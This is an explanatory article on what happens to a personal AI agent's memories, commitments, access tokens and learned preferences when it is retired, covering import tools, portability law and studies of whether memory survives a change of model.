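# Retiring personal AI agents and home robots: what happens to their memories, commitments and learned preferences

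## What does a personal agent accumulate, and what does retiring it involve?

A personal AI agent is an assistant, companion or home robot that remembers one user or household over time and may act for them. Its retirement is the permanent end of that service, regardless of who decides it or why. After a year or two of use, an agent holds things its user would struggle to rebuild: old conversations, notes about health and plans, working habits learned from corrections, half-finished errands, and access to email, calendars and shopping accounts. These are held in different places, controlled by different companies, and do not all end at the same time.

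A current example is OpenAI's dots, which the company launched as always-on agents in September 2026 in *Introducing dots*. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot begins with its own computer, the apps its user connects and the context already in ChatGPT's memory, then learns how the user likes to work. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), John Voorhees of MacStories describes setting one up and naming it Puck. At first Puck could reach only its own virtual Linux machine, and it requested access to more tools as tasks required them.

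New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a briefing for policymakers, divides a personal agent into a language model that reasons, an orchestrator that plans the steps, outside tools, memory, login credentials and a persistent profile that ties the agent to one person. A provider can replace the model without changing the rest, or a user can disconnect the tools and keep the memory, so it helps to know what each part holds.

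### What the agent holds

Raw history is the unaltered record of conversations, events and, in a robot, sensor data. For a cloud assistant, it is stored on the provider's servers, and the user can read and delete past conversations. It often includes data from other companies' services. According to OpenAI's instructions for deleting chats, disconnecting Gmail or Google Drive from ChatGPT does not delete conversations that drew on those accounts.

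Derived memory is what the system makes from that history, such as notes, summaries, a profile of the user, search indexes and graphs of linked facts. Cloud providers keep it on their own servers and show the user part of it. ChatGPT has a memory summary page, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* calls the summary a high-level view that may omit details, including some from sources the page does not list individually. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can quickly find and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption the system made about them is much harder to see.

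People who run open-source agents can keep the memory on their own machines and read it. Its contents depend on the agent's design. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source agents and components. An assistant called GAIA accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user. A companion called Miru also stores the model's impressions of the user, which the user never confirms. Users can't tell from an ordinary conversation which kind of record a reply is based on.

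Learned preferences are what the agent has inferred about how the user wants things done. Most are stored as text in derived memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, includes the examples of a vegetarian and a traveler who wants hotels with strong air conditioning. Preferences can also end up in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting that allows this is on. Anything one person's chats contribute this way is mixed into a model that everyone shares, and the user cannot find or read it.

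A commitment is something the agent has agreed to do for the user or a third party but has not yet done. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples: asking a store for a refund because a recently bought TV is now $300 cheaper, watching several websites for a suitable apartment, and rearranging shifts at a volunteer event. The provider's servers hold the task, but the store or the volunteers also expect something to happen and may see only their own part of it. Some commitments never reach a task list. GAIA acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, so an intention the user merely mentioned exists only in the conversation.

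An agent needs delegated permission to reach the store or the inbox. This is usually a token, a string of characters that an outside service issues and accepts in place of the user's password. The provider stores the token and the outside service keeps its own record, so the user has two places to check. Dynamoi, a small online promotion service, shows customers when they granted an assistant access and whether that access is still live, and lets them disconnect it. Access to the user's own computer requires a separate grant. Voorhees had to authorize his dot on each Mac from that Mac.

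The underlying model's manner (its tone, its judgment, the phrases it favors) does not belong to the user. It comes from parameters that a cloud provider runs for all its customers, and users of a closed model cannot inspect or copy them. Users often take this manner to be the agent itself. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built companions on general-purpose models by adding memory files, timers and tools; nine of them described the result as a romantic partner. One participant had programmed her agent to wake on a schedule, and after one such wake-up it looked up a school she had once mentioned regretting. She knew she had set the timer, but she said the search "was something he decided at that moment." The study recruited ten enthusiasts through social media, so it cannot show how common this feeling is. In her case, though, the choice that moved her came from a particular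 model working on her stored history, and a different model given the same files might have chosen something else.

### How a note gets back to the model

Chatting with a language model does not ordinarily change it. It seems to remember things about a user because a program gives it text containing them along with the new question. Suppose a user asks a system to remember a trip to Singapore in July, an example OpenAI uses. A typical system then goes through four steps.

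1. *Writing.* The model calls a small program, which in ChatGPT is named "bio," and passes it a sentence such as "User is traveling to Singapore in July."
2. *Storing.* The program saves the sentence under the user's account, separately from the conversation. Many systems also compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that a search can find similar texts.
3. *Retrieving.* Weeks later the user asks what to pack for a work trip. The system computes an embedding of the question, compares it with those of the stored notes and picks the closest. If the list of notes is short, it can skip the search and take them all.
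4. *Inserting.* The program adds the Singapore note to the text that the model receives with the question. The answer mentions heat and sudden rain, and the user may never see the note that prompted it.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during the conversation and depended on strong cues such as the word "remember." The notes went out of date and could contradict one another. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's example of an account that held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle." In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many conversations and updates the memory without a request from the user. The June 2026 version relies on that process. For example, if a note says the user is going to Singapore in July, the process changes it after the trip to say that the user went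 there in July 2026.

Other agents do similar work while their users are away. OpenClaw, one of the assistants that Feng and colleagues examined, has an optional job that consolidates recent recalls into a lasting memory file without notifying the user. The companion pulse also records the agent's own activity. On a timer, it prompts the model to choose between exploring, creating, making contact or resting, and it saves an episode even if the model rests. The agent's record therefore grows even when the user doesn't open the app.

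The change from notes to synthesis makes an agent's memory harder to copy at retirement. Someone can copy a list of notes line by line, but a synthesis changes from week to week, so a copy captures only one day's version, and the user may not see all of it. Products differ in how much they show. In 2025 the developer Simon Willison praised Anthropic's Claude for running its memory lookups as visible tool calls, and contrasted this with the dossier that ChatGPT assembled out of his sight.

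### What real memories contain

Researchers seldom see such notes, because providers hold them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) used records donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users obtained their records through the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of their data. The researchers extracted every call to the bio program and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users, an average of about 32 each.

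The researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember," "store" and "forget," and found an explicit request behind only 84 of these entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the rest unasked. A keyword search will miss some requests phrased in other ways, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that most entries were unrequested. Forty of the 65 people had never made a detectable request.

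About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Of the 65 people, 59 had personal data in their memories and 35 had the specially protected kind, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not proactively save sensitive information. About half of all entries (52%) recorded something psychological, usually a desire or goal but sometimes a fear or loneliness. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labeling, and it agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time on the personal-data categories and 93% on the psychological ones.

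Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the ChatGPT memories they studied were directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, and it is somewhat inflated because the history included earlier memories. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some memories were unfairly scored low because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. Others were guesses, as when one person asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

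So a successor that receives such a list gets mostly true statements, some guesses, and very little that the user chose to include. A user who checked only the items they remembered requesting would review about one in twenty-five. The study covers the older, itemized notes but not the background synthesis, which is harder for users to inspect and which nobody has yet audited this way.

### The events that end an agent

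Six kinds of event can end an agent's service, and they differ mainly in who is left to run the servers afterward. A provider may replace the model and keep the product going, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o. It may withdraw the product but stay in business. The company may fail. A law or regulator may forbid the service, perhaps in only one country. A device may lose the support it depends on, as happened to Moxie, a companion robot for children. Finally, the user may leave.

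The table gives the usual result of each, inferred from where each kind of state is stored. Actual results can be better or worse, depending on how careful the provider is. "Stranded" means something still exists but no longer works for the user. Learned preferences have the same result as the notes if they are stored as text, and the same result as the model if they are stored in its parameters.

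| Event | Usually preserved | Usually stranded | Usually destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replaced | History, notes, permissions, most commitments | The old model's manner | Little |
| Product withdrawn | Whatever the user exports in time | Open commitments, live tokens, the model's manner | History and notes, once the provider clears its servers |
| Company fails | Copies the user already has | History and notes on the company's servers, open commitments, live tokens | The running service, and perhaps later the data |
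| Law forbids the service | Copies the user already has | History and notes behind the block, open commitments | Anything the authorities order erased |
| Device loses support | The hardware and the files on it | Local files that no other software can read | Cloud memory and the agent's manner, if the servers close |
| User leaves | Exports, and records at outside services | Forgotten tokens and unfinished tasks | Account data, if the user deletes the account |

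Commitments and tokens are stranded in most rows because they also involve outside parties. When an agent's servers close, the store isn't automatically told that nobody will follow up on the refund.

### Moving, deleting and handing over

Migration copies an agent's memory or other state into a successor. Deletion removes it from every place that holds it. A handover covers more, passing memory, commitments and permissions to a successor or back to the user. No single control does all of this, and even deletion is split across separate controls in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's memory instructions. Users have to delete a chat and any saved memory that came from it separately. Turning memory off doesn't delete chats either, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it back on. The option "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the information from its source. OpenAI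 may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

These operations also interfere with each other. Deleting the agent's data first leaves nothing to move, but moving it first creates a second copy that a later deletion must also cover. Revoking the agent's access to an inbox protects the user's mail, but it also stops the agent from following up on a refund request that is waiting for the store's reply. If the user leaves the access in place until the refund arrives, an agent they may no longer be monitoring keeps a valid access token.

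## What can a user take to a new assistant?

By late 2026, a user leaving one major chatbot can take much of what they told it to another, but the tools transfer little besides text. Users have to move the data themselves, and there are two main ways to do it. They can ask the old assistant to write down what it knows about them and paste the answer into the new one, or they can download their chat archive and upload the file. When Google launched its importer in March 2026, Android Authority pointed out that it had no direct link to other companies' chatbots.

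### Pasting a summary

Anthropic's Claude has offered this route since March 2026. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the steps.

1. The user starts an import in Claude's settings and copies a ready-made prompt. It asks for every stored memory and anything learned from past chats, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The topics include tone and format, personal details, projects, tools, and corrections the user has made.
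2. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, which writes out a list.
3. The user removes anything they would rather not pass on and pastes the rest into Claude.
4. Claude extracts what it treats as key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review.

Gemini's version is much the same. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini supplies the prompt and opens a new chat for the pasted details.

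The second step is the weak point because the old model selects what goes on the list. Anthropic's prompt instructs the model not to summarize or omit anything and then to confirm that the list is complete, but the model is then checking its own work. It may also lack access to some of the stored memories. Mem, a note-taking service with its own import prompt, warns that an assistant can summarize only the history and memory available in that conversation or account.

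The old assistant's settings also affect how complete the summary is. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises people to switch on ChatGPT's memory a few hours beforehand and to choose its Thinking mode, which produces a more thorough summary. A user who saw only a less thorough summary would have no way to tell that something was missing.

A user could check that the list is complete by comparing it with the full store, but ChatGPT's memory page shows only part of that store. Running the prompt twice and looking for differences can help, but it won't reveal an item that both runs left out. A list from Claude is easier to check, since Anthropic says its settings page displays the memory exactly as Claude sees it.

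Memories can also be lost during import. Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work, so Claude may not keep imported personal details unrelated to work, and the company still calls imports experimental. Someone who spent a year telling ChatGPT about a sister's illness could paste those memories into Claude, find them missing from its saved entries, and have to add them again by hand. Even when Claude keeps a note, that doesn't guarantee it will use the note well.

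### Uploading the archive

An uploaded archive contains the conversations themselves rather than the old model's selection from them. The user requests an export in ChatGPT's or Claude's settings, waits up to a day for the download, and uploads the ZIP file to Gemini. Google accepts up to five files a day, each up to 5 GB. The old chats then appear in Gemini's chat list with their own icon, and the user can search, continue or delete them. Google promised in *Make the switch* (2026) that people could pick up where they left off. Meta also accepts chat files, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

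Exporting the archive can be awkward. According to *換AI不用重教一次* (蘇, 2026), a guide to moving between Claude and ChatGPT in the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, the file Claude users download from their email is an index with two long links and contains no conversations. The user has to open it in a text editor and copy a link into a browser. Anyone else who gets those links could download the data. Claude's phone apps can't export, and on company plans only the organization's primary owner can.

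Importing the archive also transfers everything in it, including conversations the user has forgotten. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training its models. A user who opted out of training at the old provider therefore has to check Google's setting too.

As of April 2026, Google did not offer either kind of import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to people signed in with work or school accounts. It was still advertising both elsewhere in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

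### Does ChatGPT accept imports?

A user can take an agent's setup to a new assistant, but mainly from work agents. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* describes a tool that copies another agent's setup into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It transfers instructions, settings, project folders, subagents, chats from the last 30 days, and skills, which are reusable directions for a kind of task. The ChatGPT desktop app has a similar importer, which supports only Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Cursor and also transfers Claude Code's project memories, according to the technology site KOCPC. OpenAI had mentioned automatic syncing, but a new chat that KOCPC's reviewer started in Claude had not reached ChatGPT an hour later. In China, the work version of the Doubao assistant offers a similar one-click import from ChatGPT and Claude Code, according to 凤凰网's *豆包工作新增数据导入* (2026).

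For moving ordinary memories from Claude to ChatGPT, 蘇 recommends a workaround. The user gives Claude its own exported archive and asks for a single file covering their background, preferred style, lasting preferences, current projects with dates, and anything contradictory or out of date. They upload this file to ChatGPT, tell it to save the useful facts one at a time, and check the list of what it saved. Unlike Anthropic's prompt, 蘇's lets Claude record something as a decision only if the user explicitly agreed to it, so that Claude's old suggestions aren't recorded as the user's plans.

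Uploading the raw archive to ChatGPT achieves less. Even when someone moves between two of their own accounts, OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says the file serves only as reference material in one conversation and does not recreate the old chats.

The table compares the three routes. "Not offered" means that the company's instructions do not list the item.

| What the old assistant held | Pasted summary | Archive uploaded to Gemini | ChatGPT's import from work agents |
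|---|---|---|---|
| Past chats | No | Yes | Last 30 days |
| Notes and stated preferences | Those the old model lists | Only as they appear in chats | Instruction files and Claude Code's project memories |
| Inferred profile | Whatever the old model reports | Not offered; Gemini would have to infer it again | Not offered, apart from those project memories |
| Uploaded files | A description at most | Not offered | Files in project folders |
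| Custom assistants | A description at most | Not offered | Skills and subagents |
| Projects | Names and goals, as text | Not offered | Yes, using the same folders |
| Scheduled tasks | A description at most | Not offered | Not offered |
| Connected accounts | No | Not offered | Connection settings; the user may have to sign in again |

A user can easily mistake a transferred description of a task for a task that is still running. If the old agent was pursuing a refund, the new one may have a record of the request but do nothing to follow it up.

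### Choosing what to bring

None of these importers helps the user sort through an archive before handing it over. In 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights nonprofit, built a tool for this called Selective Memory. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file and uses keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, then saves a clean file for the new service. Everything runs on the user's own device, so no additional company sees the archive during sorting.

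The tool is open source, and its rules are simple enough for anyone to inspect. But they miss things, such as a conversation about being afraid to go home that contains none of the listed words. The categories also may not suit every user. In Goma or Aleppo, ethnicity, religion or attendance at a protest can be more dangerous to reveal than a bank balance. The current version requires users to install Python and review conversations one by one, which few people with years of chats will do. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration meant to push AI companies to build the same step into their own products.

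Selective Memory also works on chats, so it can't remove an inference from a profile that the user has never seen. And it can't remove the risk of exporting at all, because the export puts a readable record of everything the user has told an assistant on a phone or laptop, where a partner, a thief or a border guard may find it.

### Memory that the user keeps

Several groups would rather keep memory outside any single assistant, so that users don't have to move it. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a March workshop organized with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud division, proposes a user-controlled store that different assistants consult. In one example, a pupil named Alice switches math apps and authorizes the new one to read only her math progress and learning preferences. When the app requests information, a policy service checks what she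 has allowed, a second component selects only the entries the task needs, and a log records who read what. The new app writes her later progress back to the same store.

Under this design, replacing an assistant would mean revoking one permission and granting another. The report also recommends that the store keep facts declared by users separate from inferences made by models, with both open to correction. According to the report, earlier personal data stores, often called pods, attracted few users, partly because people had to host them themselves. The companies best placed to build such a store also profit most from keeping memory locked in. Revoking permission stops an assistant from reading more, but its provider may already have copies of what it read.

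A simpler approach is to store memory as ordinary files, as in nanoMuse, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own phone and computer. Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *nanoMuse*, argue that people should be able to open, correct and delete these files, and export them in a form another agent can read. They want each line to record which model wrote it, when, and with what confidence, because a strong model may later rely on a weak model's guess. They plan to add this record. They also report that Meta's Muse, a closed personal agent launched in September 2026, lets users open and edit its memory files, and that three of those files have the same names as files in the open-source agent OpenClaw. The shared names suggest that designers are settling on similar layouts, though they don't amount to a standard.

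*MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard container, the MemCube, which stores a piece of memory with its provenance and version history. It can hold plain text, a model's temporary internal state, or changes to the model's parameters. Plain text is by far the easiest to move between vendors, since internal states and parameters generally fit only the model that produced them. The main results for MemOS come from a benchmark that tests recall of long conversations, and it doesn't test whether a MemCube would still work with a different provider.

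Two other proposals concentrate on the file format. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes an open standard for memory across vendors. Exports in its *Portable Memory* format are plain files that work offline, and programs must keep intact and pass on any part they don't recognize. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit whose founding partners are Apple, Google and Meta, describes its common format for chat histories in *AI & Data Portability*. Either format would help only if the companies behind the big assistants agreed to support it. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists distrust between services among the main barriers, along with poor usability and incompatible systems.

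### What the law requires

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to data portability. They can get the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, and can have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The right applies to automated processing based on the person's consent or on a contract with them.

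Article 20 of the GDPR lets users take only the personal data they have "provided" to a service. In guidance revised in 2017, EU data protection authorities read this as covering what a person entered and what the service observed them doing, such as their search history. They excluded inferences because the company creates these itself. So a user's message "I don't eat meat" is covered, but an inference in their profile that they worry about their health is generally not. A separate right of access, in Article 15, lets people see such inferences but doesn't require a format that another service can use.

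AI memories fit this division poorly. Dash and colleagues found that most ChatGPT memories were based directly on what users wrote, but others were inferences, so a single list contains both kinds. The 2017 guidance predates assistants with memory and doesn't cover how to classify a paraphrase.

Article 20 also places its duty on the company the user is leaving. It does not require a new provider to accept the data, so Google could withhold its importer from the region with the strongest portability right.

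Newer EU laws add duties in particular cases. The Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeeper" companies to give users continuous, real-time access to data those users provided or generated. It can cover virtual assistants, but it binds a company only for services that the European Commission has designated. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate and share it with others. It covers home robots, and voice assistants insofar as they interact with a connected product, but it does not give users a right to the insights a company derives from the data.

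The United States leaves data access and portability largely to the states. California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see them. However, the law's requirement for a machine-readable copy covers information obtained from the consumer. Utah passed a portability law in 2025, but it is for social networks.

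### Should portability be mandatory?

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) argues that an assistant becomes more useful the more it knows about its user, so leaving becomes harder every month. Brcic wants the law to require "complete portability of AI memory graphs," including inferences. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* treats users' control over this data as more important than disputes about training data and chips. The industry-backed Data Transfer Initiative also warns, in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), that companies have a financial incentive to use people's data to lock them in, as earlier online services did.

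Nobody has shown how strong this lock-in is. Brcic lists the measurements still needed, including how long a user takes to reach the same performance on a new platform. The import tools cast some doubt on the strongest version of the claim, since a user can now move a basic profile in minutes. They help much less when an assistant runs projects and scheduled tasks.

Portability also risks exposing private information. Tech and Social Cohesion want people to be free to leave, but point out that "a portable profile is also a portable dossier." An archive may describe a user's illnesses and debts, as well as relatives who never agreed to the transfer. A law that made companies send such files to any service a user named would help small competitors, but also scammers who persuade users to click "transfer" to a fraudulent app. The principles in Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for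 AI personal data portability* (2025) therefore call for both companies in a direct transfer to vet each other's security and verify the user's identity. An incumbent could use vetting as an excuse to turn rivals away, so a mandate would need someone other than the incumbent to set the test.

The two sides disagree most about inferred profiles. Leaving them out of a transfer preserves part of the old provider's advantage, but moving them automatically would spread guesses the user may never have read, along with any instructions someone had planted among them. Requiring providers to show users each inference and let them delete it before a transfer would address most of both concerns. But this review would take users a lot of time, and using CDT's tool already takes more patience than most people are likely to have.

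## Does transferred memory still work in a different model?

A new agent can receive all of its predecessor's notes and still answer questions about the user less accurately. The software reports no error, so the user notices the loss only when the new agent gets something wrong that the old one got right. The size of the loss depends on the form of the memory and on which model wrote it.

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, September 2026) reports the main controlled test so far. The study separates two jobs that a single model usually does. The writer turns a history into stored memory, and the reader later answers questions from it. After an upgrade, the stored memory still comes from the old writer, but the reader is new. By testing each combination of writer and reader, the researchers could tell whether a fact was lost when the old model wrote its notes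 or when the new model used them.

### Four ways to store the same history

Goyal and Ray stored each history in four formats:

- Raw history is the complete transcript, which the reader receives with every question. Storage loses nothing, but a long history becomes slow and expensive to read.
- Retrieved passages are chunks of the transcript, each with an embedding. A search gives the reader the eight chunks closest to the question, and it can miss the right one.
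- Notes are prose summaries that the writer produces within a size limit. The writer chooses what to leave out and how to phrase the rest.
- A fact graph is a set of short statements in a fixed form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday." The researchers set the list of allowed relations, and the writer fills in only the values. A fact that fits none of the relations has no place in the graph.

Only notes and fact graphs need a model to write them. The other two kinds of memory keep the original wording, so the researchers used them as controls when they changed which model did the writing.

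The test used 48 artificial histories with 160 questions about each. The questions covered direct facts, changes over time, contradictions, links between several facts, and different names for the same thing. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training or guessed them. A program checked the responses for exact matches. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each took both roles.

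To measure what a swap costs, Goyal and Ray compare the new model with itself:

Retained performance = (new model's score with the old model's memory − chance) ÷ (new model's score with its own memory − chance)

The numerator and denominator use the same reader, so a weak reader isn't mistaken for a failed migration. A ratio of 1 means that inheriting the memory didn't reduce performance.

For example, Qwen answered 47.2% of questions correctly using its own notes and 33.9% using Llama's notes on the same histories. Chance was effectively zero, so Qwen retained about 72% of its performance (33.9 ÷ 47.2). Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, scoring 47.5% compared with 37.6%, a ratio of 1.26.

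### What happened after the swap

| Memory | Reader | Score with its own memory | Score with inherited memory | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Fact graph | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Fact graph | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

Fact graphs barely changed, but notes changed a great deal, and in opposite directions, because the two models differed in how much they wrote down. In a calibration run with a generous size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% despite taking up more space.

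To trace the errors further, Goyal and Ray gave the model reading the notes the exact stored notes that bore on a question, and then the original event. If the right notes helped, the problem had been search, and if only the original event helped, the problem was in the notes themselves. Averaged over both models, notes fell 58 points short of a perfect score, and errors in writing the notes accounted for about 80% of that gap. When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, accuracy fell by about one point. The new model had trouble mostly because facts were missing, and unfamiliar phrasing mattered little.

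The table also shows how a switch would affect a user's results. Someone who moved from Llama to Qwen and kept Llama's notes would see accuracy drop from 37.6% to 33.9%, although Qwen could have reached 47.2% by making its own notes from the transcripts. Someone who moved from Qwen to Llama and kept Qwen's notes would see almost no change, from 47.2% to 47.5%. Llama's 9.91-point gain is relative to starting again with its own notes, so the user would not experience it as an improvement.

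A summary pasted from one chatbot into another is also a set of model-written notes, so it probably has the same weakness.

Fact graphs did well partly because the researchers designed the relations around the events in their own histories. A graph can easily record a deadline or an employer, but it would either omit a user's reasons for avoiding a relative or reduce them to something misleading. The readers also searched the graph differently from the notes, so the storage format alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

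### When only half the index moves

Retrieving stored passages relies on embeddings, which can be compared only with others from the same embedding model. A provider that upgrades that model therefore has to recompute every stored embedding, and may be tempted to do so gradually when there are millions of them.

Goyal and Ray upgraded a widely used embedding model from version 1.0 to version 1.5. Both versions turn a passage into 1,024 numbers, so a database accepts a mix of the two without an error, even though the numbers don't mean the same thing. With the old index, the reader models answered 42.6% of questions correctly. Recomputing every embedding with the new version raised this by 11.90 points. An index with half old and half new embeddings gained only 4.96 points, so the service would have seemed to improve while missing more than half of the possible gain. It is safer to build the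 new index separately and switch over once it is complete.

### Repairing inherited memory

Goyal and Ray also tested whether a new model could repair the memory it had inherited. They counted a repair as successful if it brought accuracy to at least 90% of what the new model achieved with memory built directly for it.

Neither model reached that target for any of the 48 histories when working from the notes alone. With the raw history available, Qwen reached it for 34 of 48, at a median cost of about $0.76 per success. Llama reached it for none because every attempt hit the output limit, though a higher limit might have changed that. Recomputing embeddings succeeded every time, for about a cent per history. Rebuilding fact graphs also reached the target for all 48 histories in both directions, at almost no cost.

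So a user or provider who expects to change models has good reason to keep the raw history, although it is the most sensitive data to keep. The repair model must also be able to process that history, which is worth testing before the old service closes.

The researchers fixed four predictions in a signed file before collecting their main results. Each required an effect reliably larger than five points, the size they considered worth acting on.

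| Prediction | Estimated effect in points | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes lose performance when the writer and reader differ | −1.47 | No |
| A half-migrated index is less accurate than a rebuilt one | +6.95 | Yes |
| Notes lose more than fact graphs after a swap | −1.51 | No |
| Repair from raw history beats repair from notes alone | +8.90 | Yes |

The first and third predictions failed because they were about the average of the two directions, where Qwen's loss cancelled Llama's gain. A user moving in the worse direction would still see a loss, even though the average is near zero.

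These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to ChatGPT or Claude. They come from a single pair of models, both small and already old in 2026. The histories were scripted and short enough for either model to read in full, which years of real conversation may not be. The retrieval system was basic and missed the needed evidence about 40% of the time. Current models probably leave less out of their notes. But no model can recover a fact from notes that omit it, so that result should hold for better models too.

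Users and developers can run a rough check themselves. Goyal and Ray found that the score on 20 fixed questions predicted the score on the other 140 with an average error of about 10 points. Twenty questions with known answers would therefore expose a disastrous migration but could easily miss a moderately bad one.

### Newer models and other kinds of memory

Experiments with more recent commercial models also show that memory works differently across models. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that require several facts in sequence and changed the model between steps. The models included small versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a pilot study, the models wrote different things from the same context, and rewording a memory led to different answers.

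The team then trained two small language models. One cleans up each note as an agent writes it, and the other reformats stored notes for the model that will read them next. In one example, the second model formats the names and birth years of two films' directors as a short list for a GPT model, a table for a Gemini model, and a chain of reasoning steps for a Claude model. On the 2WikiMultihopQA question set, this approach scored 61.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 50.8 for the best existing memory system they tried. The three test sets were small, with 62 to 159 questions each, and none dealt with personal memory.

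This seems to conflict with Goyal and Ray's finding that rewriting notes did not help. The results probably differ because of what the notes contained. Yang and colleagues trained their translators on runs that had gone well, and one translator worked while the original evidence was still available. Goyal and Ray asked a model to rephrase finished notes that already lacked the facts. Good presentation can help a model use the facts in a note, but even the trained translators sometimes passed on gaps from an incomplete one.

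Short, explicit instructions may transfer more easily. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping rules for correcting speech transcripts in a text file, such as placing the word "dollars" after an amount. The paper reports that a file written by a model from one family improved corrections by a model from another. A user's standing instructions are more like these rules than like a summary of a year's conversations, though nobody has made that comparison directly.

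### Facts that have to be worked out again

Some personal memories go out of date even if the agent copies them perfectly. Suppose a user defines an important contact as someone they have met a certain number of times recently. The agent checks the calendar and saves a list of Ana, Ben and Chloé. If a meeting is cancelled or the user changes the definition, the saved list may be wrong.

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Each test world covers twelve months of an invented person's email, messages, calendar, contacts, tasks and notes. A memory system derives 48 items from these records. Forty-two are facts that someone could look up, such as a contact's employer, and six depend on how the person defines terms such as "important contact", "close friend" and "overdue task". The researchers then revise or delete records, change the definitions,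 switch the model that writes the memory, or export the memory to another product.

Keeping an item correct takes two steps. The system has to detect that something has changed, and then it has to repair the item. Xu and colleagues relate these to the final score in one equation:

Share of changed items answered correctly = (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *a*

Here *m* is the share of changes the system misses, *r* is its accuracy on items it recalculates, and *a* is its accuracy on the changed items it missed. In one comparison, the first system never detected that a definition had changed, so *m* was 1 and its score was *a*, or 7.5%. The second detected nearly every change, so *m* was close to 0, but its model recalculated only 6.7% of the items correctly. The two scores are almost the same, but improving the first system requires better detection, while improving the second requires a better way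 to recalculate.

Switching the writer did little damage overall. At least 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct, whether the new model was the same size, larger or smaller. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 depended on personal definitions, although such items made up only six of the 48 in each world. The loss was much smaller than Qwen's 13-point loss with Llama's notes, partly because it counts only answers that were right before the switch and so leaves out anything the old writer had already lost. The new writer also still had access to the original records.

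None of the four open models that Xu and colleagues tested correctly repaired more than a quarter of the definition-based items that had changed, while a program that applied the definition exactly got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% when it received every relevant record, but it used up to about 44,000 tokens (word fragments) on a single item. Qwen3.5-9B got only 7.1% right with the same records, so more evidence was not enough for that model. Asking Qwen to write a small program for each definition, then running that program on the records, worked much better.

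When someone changes agents, the rule for making a list is therefore often more useful than the list itself. A successor that receives "important contacts: Ana, Ben, Chloé" can only repeat those names. If it also receives the rule and access to the calendar, it can work out a new list next month.

An export can also preserve the ability to detect changes. In the researchers' own memory system, each item has a key that records the state of its inputs, the version of the definition and the model that wrote it. They exported the memory in the *Portable Memory* format and imported it into a second program. The imported copy performed exactly as well as the original with the keys, but detected no later changes without them. A pasted summary has no keys, so its contents stay unchanged until the user or the new agent corrects them.

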